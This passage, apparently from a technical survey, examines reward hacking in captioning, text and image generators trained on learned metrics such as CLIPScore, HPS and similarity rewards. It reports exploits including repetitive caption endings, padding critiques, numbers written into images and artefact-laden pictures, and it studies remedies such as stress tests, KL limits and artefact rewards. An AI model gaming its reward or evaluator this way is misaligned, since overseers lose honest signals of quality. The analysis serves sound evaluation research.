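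Artificial systems of this kind are unrealistic, and the tilt towards adequacy partly reflects the experts' view that adequacy errors are worse. Shayegh and colleagues take no position on the right balance. Fluency still matters for optimisation, because training can wreck it, as the "motionn" caption showed, and ratings of uniformly fluent systems can't show whether a metric penalises broken text.

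### CLIPScore as a worked case

Several teams have now put CLIPScore through most of these tests, over about five years. The early results were good. Besides the correlation of 51.2 with expert ratings, Hessel and colleagues reported 53.8 on Composite, another set of rated captions, and 34.4 (using the other variant of tau) on a set of yes-or-no crowd judgements. They also used FOIL, a test set that swaps one object in a correct caption for a similar but wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore scored the correct caption higher in 87.2% of about 32,000 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

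*An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (Ahmadi and Agrawal, 2023) tested CLIPScore on pairs of captions that shared most of their words. Each pair was made from a question about a photograph, with the right answer in one caption and a wrong answer in the other. CLIPScore failed to rank the correct caption first in 46% of 38,383 pairs, while people failed in 15% of a sample of 2,000. When the question was about a number or the time, wrong captions scored higher on average than right ones.

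The two tests probably gave different results because they used different kinds of error. Ahmadi and Agrawal took their wrong answers from a model that was given the picture, so a wrong answer often named something that was in it, such as the red of a car when the question was about someone's yellow trousers. Flaws in the dataset may explain some of the failures, since raters rejected 255 of the 2,000 generated captions they checked.

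CLIPScore is also weak at detecting changes in word order. *Are metrics measuring what they should?* reports two experiments that damaged human captions by known amounts. The first replaced 25% or 50% of the words with random ones and used a caption from another photograph as the worst grade. The second shuffled 25%, 50% or all of the words. A metric that ranked the captions perfectly by damage would have a Spearman correlation of 1 with the true order. CLIPScore reached 0.77 for replaced words but only 0.23 for shuffled ones, while BERTScore reached 0.56 and 0.71. CLIPScore alone is therefore not enough to check that captions are both accurate and readable.

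Kasai and colleagues tested how well metrics match human judgement on the best captions. Their raters gave human captions 4.56 out of 5 and the best of four models 4.25, but the CLIPScores differed by only 0.007 (0.791 and 0.784). Between the worst model and the best, a similar gap in human ratings (3.88 to 4.25) came with a CLIPScore gap of 0.038, more than five times as large. The older metrics did worse still, and CIDEr scored the human captions far below the best model's.

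These results all predate 2025 and are now out of date, because both the captions and the test sets have changed. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes two larger sets of human ratings. Polaris has 131,000 judgements from 550 people, about ten times as many as earlier sets, and Nebula covers 32,978 images with 805 annotators. CLIPScore's correlation with human ratings is 52.9 on Polaris and 47.8 on Nebula, so it still agrees moderately with people on short captions.

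For detailed captions, CLIPScore matched human judgements on only 32.5% of caption pairs in the 2025 comparisons by Cheng and colleagues, and its ranking of models had a Spearman correlation of −0.57 with the human ranking. A developer who chose models by CLIPScore would have tended to choose the worse ones. This is partly because CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a caption, but a variant for longer text also had a negative correlation, of −0.23. The same study found that the leading models' captions were as good as the human ones or better, so a metric that doesn't rank human captions first may no longer be wrong.

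### Why good agreement is not enough

A metric needs some agreement with human judgement because, when errors are normally distributed, selecting outputs by a metric whose correlation with that judgement is near zero gains almost nothing. The correlation also determines how many fewer human judgements the developer needs when later using the metric to help measure the real gain.

A metric's correlation with human ratings only tests it on flaws that the rated outputs contain. The captions that Kasai and colleagues rated lost an average of 0.01 points for fluency, and every metric's correlation with fluency was below 0.1. With so few disfluent captions in the sample, ignoring grammar would have barely lowered a metric's correlation with the overall ratings.

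Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026), in *BEiTScore*, measured how much correlation with human ratings can fail to reveal about a metric's ability to detect errors. They trained a captioning metric on human ratings, with and without first training it to distinguish correct captions from deliberately corrupted ones. The first two columns of the table give Kendall's tau with human ratings. The third gives average precision, which measures how well the scores separate correct captions from captions with one wrong object. The last gives accuracy on long captions whose error comes after the 77th token.

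| Metric | Polaris | Nebula | One wrong object | Late error in a long caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 52.9 | 47.8 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| BEiTScore without error training | 62.2 | 56.3 | 72.5 | 73.7 |
| BEiTScore | 63.2 | 56.7 | 87.3 | 90.7 |

The error training shows almost no benefit in the ratings but large gains in the other two columns, although plain accuracy on the wrong-object test rose only from 95.8% to 98.2%. CLIPScore gets zero because both captions in a pair have the same first 77 tokens and so get the same score.

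Correlation with human ratings can favour the wrong version of a metric. In *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) retrained CLIPScore in two ways. Training on correct captions alone raised its correlation with expert ratings from 53.5 to 57.4, while also using flawed captions as negative examples raised it only to 56.3. But on a test of picking the correct caption from among corrupted ones, the version trained with flawed captions beat the best established metric by 38.2 points. The established metrics all scored below 60.

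### A stress test before optimisation

The developer can remedy this by creating the missing flaws by hand. They take a few hundred good outputs, damage a copy of each in one way at a time, and score both versions with the metric.

| Damage | How to make it | Why it might score well |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeat a phrase, or name the main object again | Ahmadi and Agrawal found that CLIPScore responds to how often a caption mentions relevant objects |
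| Scrambled order | Shuffle a quarter, half and then all of the words | The right words are all still there |
| Wrong entity or number | Swap one name, object, count or date, ideally for something else in the input | Nearly everything else in the output is correct |
| Wrong language | Use a good output in a language nobody asked for | Multilingual embeddings place translations close together |
| Copied input | Return the source sentence, the prompt or text visible in the picture | Few outputs are more similar to the input than a copy of it |
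| Visible artefacts | Add a sixth finger, a watermark or a patch of noise | The subject still matches the prompt |

Neural translation metrics have failed some of these tests. Image rewards can be tested in the same way, using pairs of pictures that differ only in an artefact.

For each kind of damage, the developer should report the share of damaged outputs that score at least as high as the originals. Pooling the results would hide the worst failures, and the generator in the first Sudoku experiment needed only one flaw to exploit an otherwise accurate reward model. Before training starts, the developer should repair the metric if any kind of damage regularly raises the score, or add a second metric that penalises that damage.

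Very small drops in the score are also suspect, because a single score comes without a margin of error. Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025), in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, obtain a range for CLIPScore by masking random parts of the picture and the caption, rescoring each time and calibrating the spread. A drop much smaller than that range should hardly count as a penalty.

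A list like this covers only the flaws that somebody thought of. Ma and colleagues found others by training a captioning model to optimise each metric and reading its captions, and a developer can do the same with a short trial run. Any strange outputs that score well belong in the stress test for the next version of the metric.

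## Captions and other text rewarded for embedding similarity

A captioning model trained with CLIPScore as its reward starts to repeat words and scramble phrases, which are faults a stress test would look for. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, the source of the airport caption, is a well-documented case, with automatic scores, sample captions and a human test. Several of the automatic scores rose while the captions became repetitive and scrambled.

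### Training a captioner on CLIPScore

The team wanted more specific captions. Human captions in COCO, a standard captioning dataset, often mention only the most prominent objects, so a model trained to imitate them learns to leave out the rest. The team first gave the model 15 passes through the data in ordinary training, where it learns to predict the next word of human captions. They then ran 25 more with CLIPScore as the reward, using the self-critical update:

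Δθ ∝ (R(c_beam) − R(c_greedy)) ∇ log P(c_beam | image)

Here R is the CLIPScore, and the baseline is the score of the greedy caption, which is built by choosing the most likely next word at each step. Suppose the greedy caption scores 0.75, and the beam-search caption, identical except for a stray "area" at the end, scores 0.76. The update then favours the caption with the stray word. Once the model writes "area" by default, the greedy caption also scores 0.76, and the update favours only captions that score higher still. The baseline rises as the model changes, and no term in the update keeps the captions close to ordinary English.

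The table shows results for five kinds of training. Recall@1 is the percentage of captions for which a retrieval model ranks the right photograph first. Word recall is the percentage of words in human descriptions of the background, objects and their relations that also appear in the caption.

| Training | CLIPScore | Recall@1 | CIDEr | Word recall: background | Word recall: objects | Word recall: relations |
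|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.758 | 21.8 | 110.3 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| CIDEr reward | 0.759 | 20.9 | 124.9 | 13.1 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore | 0.772 | 24.4 | 124.6 | 13.0 | 23.4 | 21.7 |
| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 42.5 | 11.2 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 24.9 |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 35.8 | 71.0 | 21.8 | 25.5 | 27.5 |

The CLIPScore-trained model beats ordinary training on every measure here except CIDEr. Its captions also beat human captions at retrieval, where the human captions reached a recall@1 of 29.5. CIDEr fell from 110.3 to 11.2, but this may not mean the captions got worse. The team points out that a caption mentioning a restaurant's blue sign loses points if none of the human captions mentions it. Someone who saw only the table could reasonably conclude that CIDEr was the faulty metric.

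The captions rule that out. One about boats ends with "mountain horizon horizon area horizon ear motion". A caption about elephants and another about a man cycling past a train both end with "motion stance ear stance". These endings resemble the German hotel review that BLEURT scored well for unrelated sentences, but here the model adds the all-purpose text to a caption that describes the picture.

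### Why retrieval and word recall missed it

The retrieval model was also CLIP, so retrieval was not an independent check. CLIP ranks photographs by their cosine similarity with the caption, and training had raised that similarity between each caption and its own photograph. This is a case of metric interference, which means using the same or related metrics both to shape outputs and to evaluate them.

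The captions must contain more detail that CLIP can use to tell photographs apart, because a phrase that raised a caption's similarity with every photograph equally would not move the right one up the retrieval ranking. But CLIP is no better at detecting scrambled words when it retrieves photographs than when it scores captions. The model's captions beat the human captions at retrieval, which shows that they suit CLIP better, as they were optimised to do.

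Word recall does not depend on CLIP. For each of 1,000 images, five people wrote phrases about the background, objects and relations, and the metric checks which of their words appear in the caption. It has no penalty for extra words, repetition or bad word order, so adding text to a caption can never lower the score. The published code also matches parts of words, so it finds "on" inside "motion" and "car" inside "carpet". A meaningless ending can therefore raise the score slightly. Most of the gain is probably real, though, because the grammar-corrected model has about the same word recall without the strange endings.

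### A reward for grammar

To repair the captions, the team made bad examples by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in human captions. They added a small network that reads CLIP's text embedding and estimates the probability g that a caption is grammatical. They trained this network and CLIP's text encoder together, left the image encoder alone, and used a new reward:

R = 2 × CLIPScore + g

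The grammar term is large compared with what a caption can gain from similarity. The whole rise in CLIPScore from 0.758 to 0.860 adds only 0.20 in this formula, while a caption can lose up to 1 if the network scores it as ungrammatical.

CIDEr recovered to 71.0. The model kept about a third of the gain in CLIPScore and two thirds of the gain in retrieval. The airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal", which is readable but wrongly places the planes on the terminal. Adding CIDEr to the reward also prevented the collapse, but it kept very little of the gain in retrieval.

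Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared captions for 50 photographs, with ten people judging each pair. They preferred the grammar-corrected model to the CIDEr-trained one in 51.0% of judgements, preferred the CIDEr-trained one in 30.8%, and called the rest ties. The grammar-corrected model had a smaller lead over the ordinarily trained model, at 49.0% to 41.8%, and the two were almost even on relations between objects (44.6% to 44.2%). The paper describes a strong preference on every criterion, which is fair for the comparison with CIDEr, but a lead of 49.0% to 41.8% in 500 judgements could be chance.

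People compared only the grammar-corrected model, so we don't know what they would have thought of the captions with a CLIPScore of 0.860. Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024) later filled part of this gap in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*. They showed more than 50 people a photograph with two captions, one from their own model, DiCO, and one from a competitor, and asked which was more correct and which would be more helpful to someone who couldn't see the image.

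Counting ties as half, people chose the uncorrected CLIPScore model's caption over DiCO's only 11.2% of the time for helpfulness and 17.9% for correctness. For the grammar-corrected model, the figures were 41.3% and 36.7%. The uncorrected model's captions nevertheless had a higher average CLIPScore than DiCO's, 0.843 compared with 0.812. Neither study compared the uncorrected captions with those from ordinary training, so there is no direct measurement of how much worse the reward made them.

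### Two remedies from 2024

The same group at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia developed both remedies. DiCO limits how far training can move the captioner from its original model, while Self-Cap changes the reward.

DiCO starts from an objective that subtracts a penalty from the reward:

maximise: average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

It pursues this objective without reinforcement learning. The captioner writes five captions for an image, and a metric such as CLIPScore picks the winner. The researchers mostly used PAC-S, a version of CLIPScore whose CLIP model had extra training on cleaner captions. Training then minimises

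loss = −log σ(β × lead)
lead = log[P(w)/P₀(w)] − Σ γᵢ log[P(lᵢ)/P₀(lᵢ)]

Here w is the winner and the lᵢ are the four losers. P is a caption's probability under the current model and P₀ its probability under the starting model. The weights γᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for captions that scored further below the winner. The lead measures how far training has shifted probability from the losers to the winner. The function σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry formula. It flattens as the lead grows, so further training changes the model less. A larger β makes this happen sooner, which keeps the model closer to where it started.

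Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues optimised the same captioner for CLIPScore using self-critical training and, separately, DiCO. Before this training, its CLIPScore was 0.758 and its CIDEr was 126.6. Self-critical training raised CLIPScore to 0.865 but cut CIDEr to 1.1, and a learned grammar checker accepted only 2.6% of the captions. DiCO achieved about three quarters of that CLIPScore gain, reaching 0.837. Its CIDEr was 82.6, and the checker accepted 95.4% of its captions.

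Their samples also show how captions degrade under self-critical training on PAC-S. After 10,000 steps, a caption about people with umbrellas is wordy but makes sense. After 100,000, it ends "outside surface poles surface poles". The researchers stopped training when a reference-based version of the metric peaked, which happened in the first epoch with PAC-S. In the human test, people chose captions from this early-stopped model over DiCO's 44.6% of the time for helpfulness and 40.6% for correctness. The uncorrected CLIPScore model did far worse, but it differed in its reward as well as in when training stopped.

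DiCO's CLIPScore also overstates the quality of its captions. DiCO scored 0.812 and BLIP-2, a much larger model not tuned on CLIPScore, scored 0.767. That gap is nearly as large as the one between ordinary training and DiCO, but people were almost evenly split between DiCO's and BLIP-2's captions. They chose BLIP-2 49.1% of the time for helpfulness and 48.6% for correctness.

*Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) describes Self-Cap. The researchers first trained one captioner on CLIPScore and another on PAC-S until their captions degenerated. They then fine-tuned CLIP to score those captions below human ones, and used the fine-tuned CLIP as the reward for a new captioner. CIDEr reached 81.4 with this reward, compared with 40.7 with PAC-S and 1.1 with CLIPScore. Captions had an average of 2.6 repeated words, compared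 with 5.1 with PAC-S and 11.2 with CLIPScore, although ordinary training had produced only 1.5.

In this setup, the reward worked better when its bad examples were the captioners' own failures than when they included handmade imitations. The researchers based the imitations on failures they had seen, writing captions that stopped early, repeated words or swapped them. A reward trained only on the imitations gave a CIDEr of 41.2, compared with 81.4 for one trained only on the captioners' own failures. Training on both gave 60.4.

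However, hand-made errors had worked well for the 2022 grammar reward, perhaps because it had a separate term for grammar. When the two methods used the same image features, their CIDEr scores were nearly equal (72.0 for Self-Cap and 71.0 for the grammar reward), and the grammar reward left fewer repeated words (1.5 versus 2.7). These comparisons use only automatic scores, because nobody asked people to judge Self-Cap's captions.

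Rewarding captions for predicted human ratings did not work well either. The DiCO paper trained a reward model on about 50,000 captions that people had rated, then optimised the captioner against it with reinforcement learning. CIDEr fell from 126.6 to 57.9, and even CLIPScore dropped slightly. The paper suggests that the rating datasets may be too small for this purpose.

### Detailed captions since 2025

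The captioning models of 2022 to 2024 were small and wrote single-sentence captions. More recent work trains large vision-language models to write detailed descriptions, and often uses another such model as the judge. These judges can detect broken grammar, but they have their own biases.

In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested two judges for training Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to caption images. When the judge was UnifiedReward, a learned reward model, the captions got shorter until the captioner wrote only ":description". *CapRL* attributes this to UnifiedReward's training data, which contained many short captions from text-to-image datasets. When the judge was Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself, the captioner learned to write long passages unrelated to the image.

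They replaced the judge's opinion with a test of whether the caption is useful. A language model that cannot see the image answers multiple-choice questions about it, using only the caption:

reward = (number of correct answers) / (number of questions asked)

A caption that mentions a red frisbee lets the language model answer a question about the frisbee's colour. To remove questions that the language model could answer without a caption, the researchers kept only those that a vision-language model got right with the image and wrong without it. They also shuffled the answer options each time, because language models tend to favour options in certain positions.

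The captions were evaluated with Prism, which, like the question-answering reward, has a language model answer questions from the caption alone. The average score was 39.9 before reinforcement learning, 38.4 with UnifiedReward as the judge, 42.5 with Qwen as the judge and 48.3 with the question-answering reward. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters also scored 48.3.

This is metric interference again, though milder than in the retrieval test. The benchmark questions differed from the training questions, but the reward and the evaluation have the same form, and both used a version of the same 3-billion-parameter language model to answer questions. Prism also has no direct penalty for padding, which may be why the captioner that wrote irrelevant passages still gained 2.6 points.

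In a second, more convincing test, Xing and colleagues trained other vision-language models on captions for the same set of images. The average score over 12 benchmarks was 59.9 with CapRL's captions and 57.1 with those from DenseFusion, an existing dataset. This is good evidence that CapRL's captions are useful as training data. The test didn't measure whether people would prefer to read them, because it used benchmarks instead of human raters.

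A captioner can also exploit a question-answering reward by writing more, which covers more of the possible answers. The successor system, *CapRL++* (2026), penalises length to discourage verbose or redundant text. It also rewards correct timestamps in video captions, because the format could drift if only accuracy were rewarded.

A model that knows the question while it writes a description can also exploit the reward by putting its answer in the description. *Visionary-R1* (2025) trains a model to describe an image, reason about it and then answer a question, and rewards descriptions detailed enough to answer from. To prevent this exploit, the scoring prompt includes an instruction to filter out text that gives the answer.

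According to *CCCaption* (2026), reinforcement learning has also led to severe hallucinations, in which captions include details that are not in the image. A reward for completeness encourages a captioner to guess, because a correct guess raises the reward and a wrong one may not lower it. *CCCaption* therefore combines a reward for completeness with one for correctness.

Putting too much weight on correctness has the opposite effect, because a caption that mentions very little is the least likely to be wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tries to balance correctness and detail by checking differences between individual claims against the image, instead of asking a judge for one overall score. The problem was still open in August 2026, when *Re$^3$Cap* (2026) said that methods that score captions with vision-language models are highly susceptible to reward hacking. It attributes this to those models'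 limited understanding of how the parts of a scene fit together.

### Text rewarded for resembling another text

Other developers reward a text for its similarity to a reference text. This avoids comparing words with pictures, but the generator can still exploit whatever the similarity measure ignores.

Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, used the simplest version. A stronger "parent" model, GPT-4o mini, wrote one answer to each prompt, and a GPT-2 "child" model earned

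R = max(0, cos(parent, child))⁴

The exponent widens differences near the top of the scale. A cosine of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.66 and a cosine of 0.8 gives 0.41, so a gap of 0.1 becomes one of 0.25. The exponent doesn't change which of two outputs scores higher when both cosines are positive, so it can't correct an embedding model that ranks them wrongly.

Plashchinsky compared this reward with one that gave 1 for a correct output and 0 for anything else, using five short tasks: mixing colours, finding antonyms, naming categories, copying sentences and turning happy sentences into sad ones. The all-or-nothing reward stayed near zero throughout, because the child was almost never exactly right and so had nothing to learn from. The similarity reward rose on all five tasks, which shows the practical appeal of partial credit.

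It is less clear how well the child learned the tasks. In the copying task, the reward levelled off at about 0.6 to 0.8, which Plashchinsky describes as a robust copying strategy. But an exact copy would earn 1, so many outputs can't have been exact. The paper charts the reward, the KL divergence and the randomness of the outputs, but not the share of exact copies.

In the happy-to-sad task, the reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the randomness of the outputs fell almost to zero. By then the child was apparently producing only a narrow set of rewrites that scored well. A reward of 0.4 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.8, which a sentence on the right topic might reach even with the wrong mood. Plashchinsky acknowledges that generic or templated answers could exploit the reward and that the work includes no human evaluation.

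Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, applied a similar reward to Tibetan, a language with little training data. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. With s as the cosine similarity between the output and a human-made reference, the similarity reward was

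R_sim = 0 if s ≤ τ
R_sim = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

The threshold τ was set at roughly the level the model had reached after a short round of ordinary fine-tuning. If τ were 0.6, a similarity of 0.6 would earn nothing, 0.8 would earn 0.5 and 1 would earn 1. The threshold keeps the model from learning from small, noisy differences between poor outputs, because if all eight outputs in a GRPO group fall below it, they earn the same similarity reward.

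The embedding model was multilingual, so a mixture of Tibetan and Chinese could have scored well. The researchers therefore added a second reward, which was 1 if the output used only the target language's script and 0 if it mixed languages. They report that the model often mixed the two languages without this reward. In the matching experiment, which also had BLEU in the reward, removing the language reward cut similarity from 0.62 to 0.23. The researchers describe the language mixing as reward hacking, but the low similarity looks more like failed training, because a model exploiting the embedding reward should have kept its similarity high.

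Ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset achieved higher similarity, which the reward measured, than reinforcement learning did. In translation, fine-tuning reached a similarity of 0.83 and a BLEU of 0.60, compared with 0.72 and 0.45 for reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, with a score of 47.0 on a Chinese reading test, compared with 41.8 for fine-tuning.

GPT-5.2 judged the quality of the outputs. It preferred the fine-tuned model's translations by 59.2% to 33.5%, but the reinforcement-learning model's headlines by 51.2% to 35.1%. The paper describes these headlines as "more human-preferred", although it also states that no human participants were involved. The result for headlines is therefore evidence only of GPT-5.2's preferences, not those of Tibetan readers.

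A similarity reward can fail in the same way without an embedding. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read two answers, critique them and pick the better one. Existing models often chose correctly for bad reasons, so the researchers rewarded the model both for picking correctly and for writing critiques that resembled a human's. A language model listed the main points in each critique and measured the overlap.

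They first tried recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model learned to write an excessive number of critiques, which raised its reward and lowered its benchmark results. They then switched to F1, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of the model's own points that match the human's:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, even though precision should discourage a long list of guesses. Its responses became very long and its similarity reward kept rising, while it picked the better answer less often.

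A model could increase its reward by repeating itself. Suppose the human and the model each make two points, and one of the model's points matches one of the human's. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5. The system gives a similarity reward only when F1 is above 0.5, so the model gets none. If the model repeats the matching point and the scorer counts both copies, two of its three points match. Precision rises to 0.67, F1 rises to 0.57, and the model earns the full similarity reward without adding anything new. To prevent this, the researchers told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

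Before training, they had tested the similarity measures on 49 critiques that they had labelled as correct or not. A version of recall was the most accurate, agreeing with the labels 94% of the time. F1 in the same setting agreed 86% of the time, a difference of only four critiques. Recall did best on these ordinary critiques, but it was also the kind of measure that the model had exploited by writing too many.

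The human judgements in this project came mainly from existing data, for which people had written the reference critiques and the preference labels. On one set of those labels, the similarity reward raised the model's accuracy from 71.3% to 73.8%. The researchers then used the model as a reward for training a chatbot and had other language models judge the chatbot's answers. They did not have people rate the trained model's critiques.

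## Image generation tuned on learned rewards

Image generation is the reverse of captioning: a model produces a picture from a written prompt. Developers tune image generators on scores closely related to those used for captioners. CLIPScore works unchanged because it only compares an image with a text. But an image can contain everything in the prompt and still have visual faults that a caption can't have, such as garish colours or a person with three arms.

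### Choosing among finished images

In *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation* (2024), Li, Lin and colleagues measured how much selecting among generated images can, by itself, improve the match to a prompt. They took 800 prompts from professional designers and generated nine images for each with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and nine with the open model SD-XL. Three people rated how well each image matched its prompt, on a scale from 1 to 5. The team then calculated the average human rating of the images that each metric ranked first.

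One of the metrics was VQAScore, which uses a model trained to answer questions about images. The score is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes.

| Selected by | DALL-E 3, best of 3 | DALL-E 3, best of 9 | SD-XL, best of 3 | SD-XL, best of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4.11 | 4.11 | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| CLIPScore | 4.13 | 4.09 | 3.53 | 3.55 |
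| PickScore | 4.16 | 4.17 | 3.60 | 3.64 |
| VQAScore | 4.23 | 4.33 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| The human ratings | 4.46 | 4.68 | 3.84 | 4.12 |

Using VQAScore to choose the best of nine images raised the average human rating by 0.22 for DALL-E 3 and 0.27 for SD-XL. That is about 40% of the gain from choosing by human ratings. The true share is probably a little higher, because choosing the top-rated image also selects for raters' errors, which inflates the gain from human ratings. The paper's headline gain of 0.2 to 0.3 for "3 to 9" images holds only for nine. With three, the gains were 0.12 and 0.14.

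Choosing images by CLIPScore gained very little. For DALL-E 3, it gained 0.02 with three candidates and lost 0.02 with nine. Differences this small could be chance, but a useful metric should produce larger gains when there are more candidates to choose from.

The metrics' agreement with human judgement across the whole benchmark only partly predicted these results. VQAScore ordered pairs of images as people did 63.1% of the time, compared with 51.9% for CLIPScore and 50.1% for HPSv2, a preference reward model. Yet when choosing from nine SD-XL candidates, HPSv2 picked better images than CLIPScore did, and its choices had an average rating of 3.62.

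The raters judged only how well the images matched the prompt, so the study doesn't show whether the selected images were also more attractive or had fewer visible flaws. Li and colleagues also found that VQAScore miscounts large groups of objects, misses small details and misreads ambiguous phrases, for example taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs. An unmodified generator will seldom exploit these errors in nine attempts, but training can teach it to do so.

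### Writing the number instead of drawing it

An early example of such training is now history. In 2023, Black, Janner and colleagues described a method called DDPO in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* and applied it to Stable Diffusion v1.4, a model that is several generations old. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, 50 times in this case. DDPO treats every step as a decision and applies a policy-gradient update to all of them:

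∇J = average of r(x₀, c) × Σ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

Here c is the prompt, xₜ is the image with t steps left, and r is the score of the finished image x₀. Every step gets the same reward, so credit assignment is as coarse as it was for the captioning models.

One reward measured whether the picture matched the prompt. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described the picture, and BERTScore's recall measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description covered. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture. One image shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA relied on the writing and miscounted the turtles, so the picture earned a high reward. A stress test using images with the prompt written in them would have revealed this weakness.

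Other rewards changed the pictures just as much. Training on a learned aesthetic score turned natural-looking animals into artistic drawings, and a reward for large file sizes eventually produced pure noise. In a separate run with ImageReward as the reward, the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" began to drop within 25,000 scored images. Black and colleagues did not try to prevent any of this. They inspected the checkpoints and took their sample pictures from the last one before each model deteriorated, so these show the method at its best.

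### Four rewards for the same generator

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared rewards more systematically. They trained Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

- **HPS**, one of the preference reward models.
- **Grounding DINO**, an object detector that checks whether the objects in the prompt appear in the picture.
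- **A fine-tuned outcome reward model (ORM)**, a vision-language model with extra training in judging whether a finished picture matches its prompt.
- **HPS and Grounding DINO together.**

They tracked eight metrics during training, including the three rewards. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for correct objects and for matching the prompt. Training on Grounding DINO or the ORM raised the score used as the reward, while the scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. The combined reward produced steadier, more moderate gains.

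Three of the metrics, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. This is especially informative for PickScore in the HPS run, because PickScore and HPS are both CLIP models fine-tuned on human choices and might have been expected to move together. The metrics in that run also started to collapse early, shortly after step 1,200.

HPS training produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, and eventually *oversaturation*, where the colours are too intense to look real. Adding Grounding DINO did not fix this because HPS still dominated the training. Grounding DINO and the ORM led to *simplification*, with plainer scenes and the main object in the middle. Objects in these pictures are easy to detect, but the pictures are less varied and less realistic.

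All four rewards also produced *artefacts*, objects with impossible or broken structure. Hong and colleagues show misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and a human body with a bear's head. Oversaturation and simplification result from what each reward measures, but none of them measures whether an object is put together properly.

### Flawed pictures that outscore clean ones

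To check this explanation, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair came from one prompt and contained one image that people judged clean and one that they judged to have artefacts. They counted how often each metric scored the clean image higher, with a tie worth half a point.

| Metric | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
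| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS and Grounding DINO have similar accuracies but fail differently. Grounding DINO was usually right when it scored the two images differently, but it gave them the same score in 143 pairs. Because of these ties, training on it does little to encourage or discourage artefacts. HPS always scored the images differently but did hardly better than chance. The aesthetic score was wrong more often than right, by 118 pairs to 84, and a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. A generator trained on it could be rewarded for adding artefacts.

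ImageReward did best among the existing metrics, but Hong and colleagues did not use it for training, so their results don't show whether an accuracy of 0.68 would be enough to limit artefacts.

### Building ArtifactReward from about 200 images

The researchers built ArtifactReward, the metric in the last row, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. They left the model's weights unchanged and optimised only the wording of the question it answers about each image.

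They started with about 200 generated images, some clean and some with artefacts, and a simple question about whether the picture contained anything unrealistic. In each round, the procedure finds images that Qwen misjudges, has a language model reflect on the mistakes and writes new versions of the question. It scores every version by how well Qwen's answers fit the labels and keeps the best few for the next round. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells Qwen to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is

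R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

where "no" means that the image has no artefacts. If Qwen gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the reward is 0.75.

The paper does not say whether the 202 test pairs are separate from the 200 or so images used to tune the question. If they overlap, the accuracy of 0.80 is too optimistic. Even at 0.80, ArtifactReward scored the flawed image higher in 39 pairs, and a generator tuned on this reward could exploit such errors.

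Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward improved the overall score on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, in every set-up tested. The overall score weights consistency with the prompt at 70%, realism at 20% and aesthetics at 10%. The table shows the results for HPS.

| Training of Janus-Pro | 1B realism | 1B aesthetics | 1B overall | 7B realism | 7B aesthetics | 7B overall |
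|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |

HPS training improved the 1-billion-parameter model, even on realism. The 7-billion-parameter model started out better and got worse overall, although its aesthetics score rose by 0.10. Someone who tracked only HPS and the aesthetics score would have counted both runs as successes.

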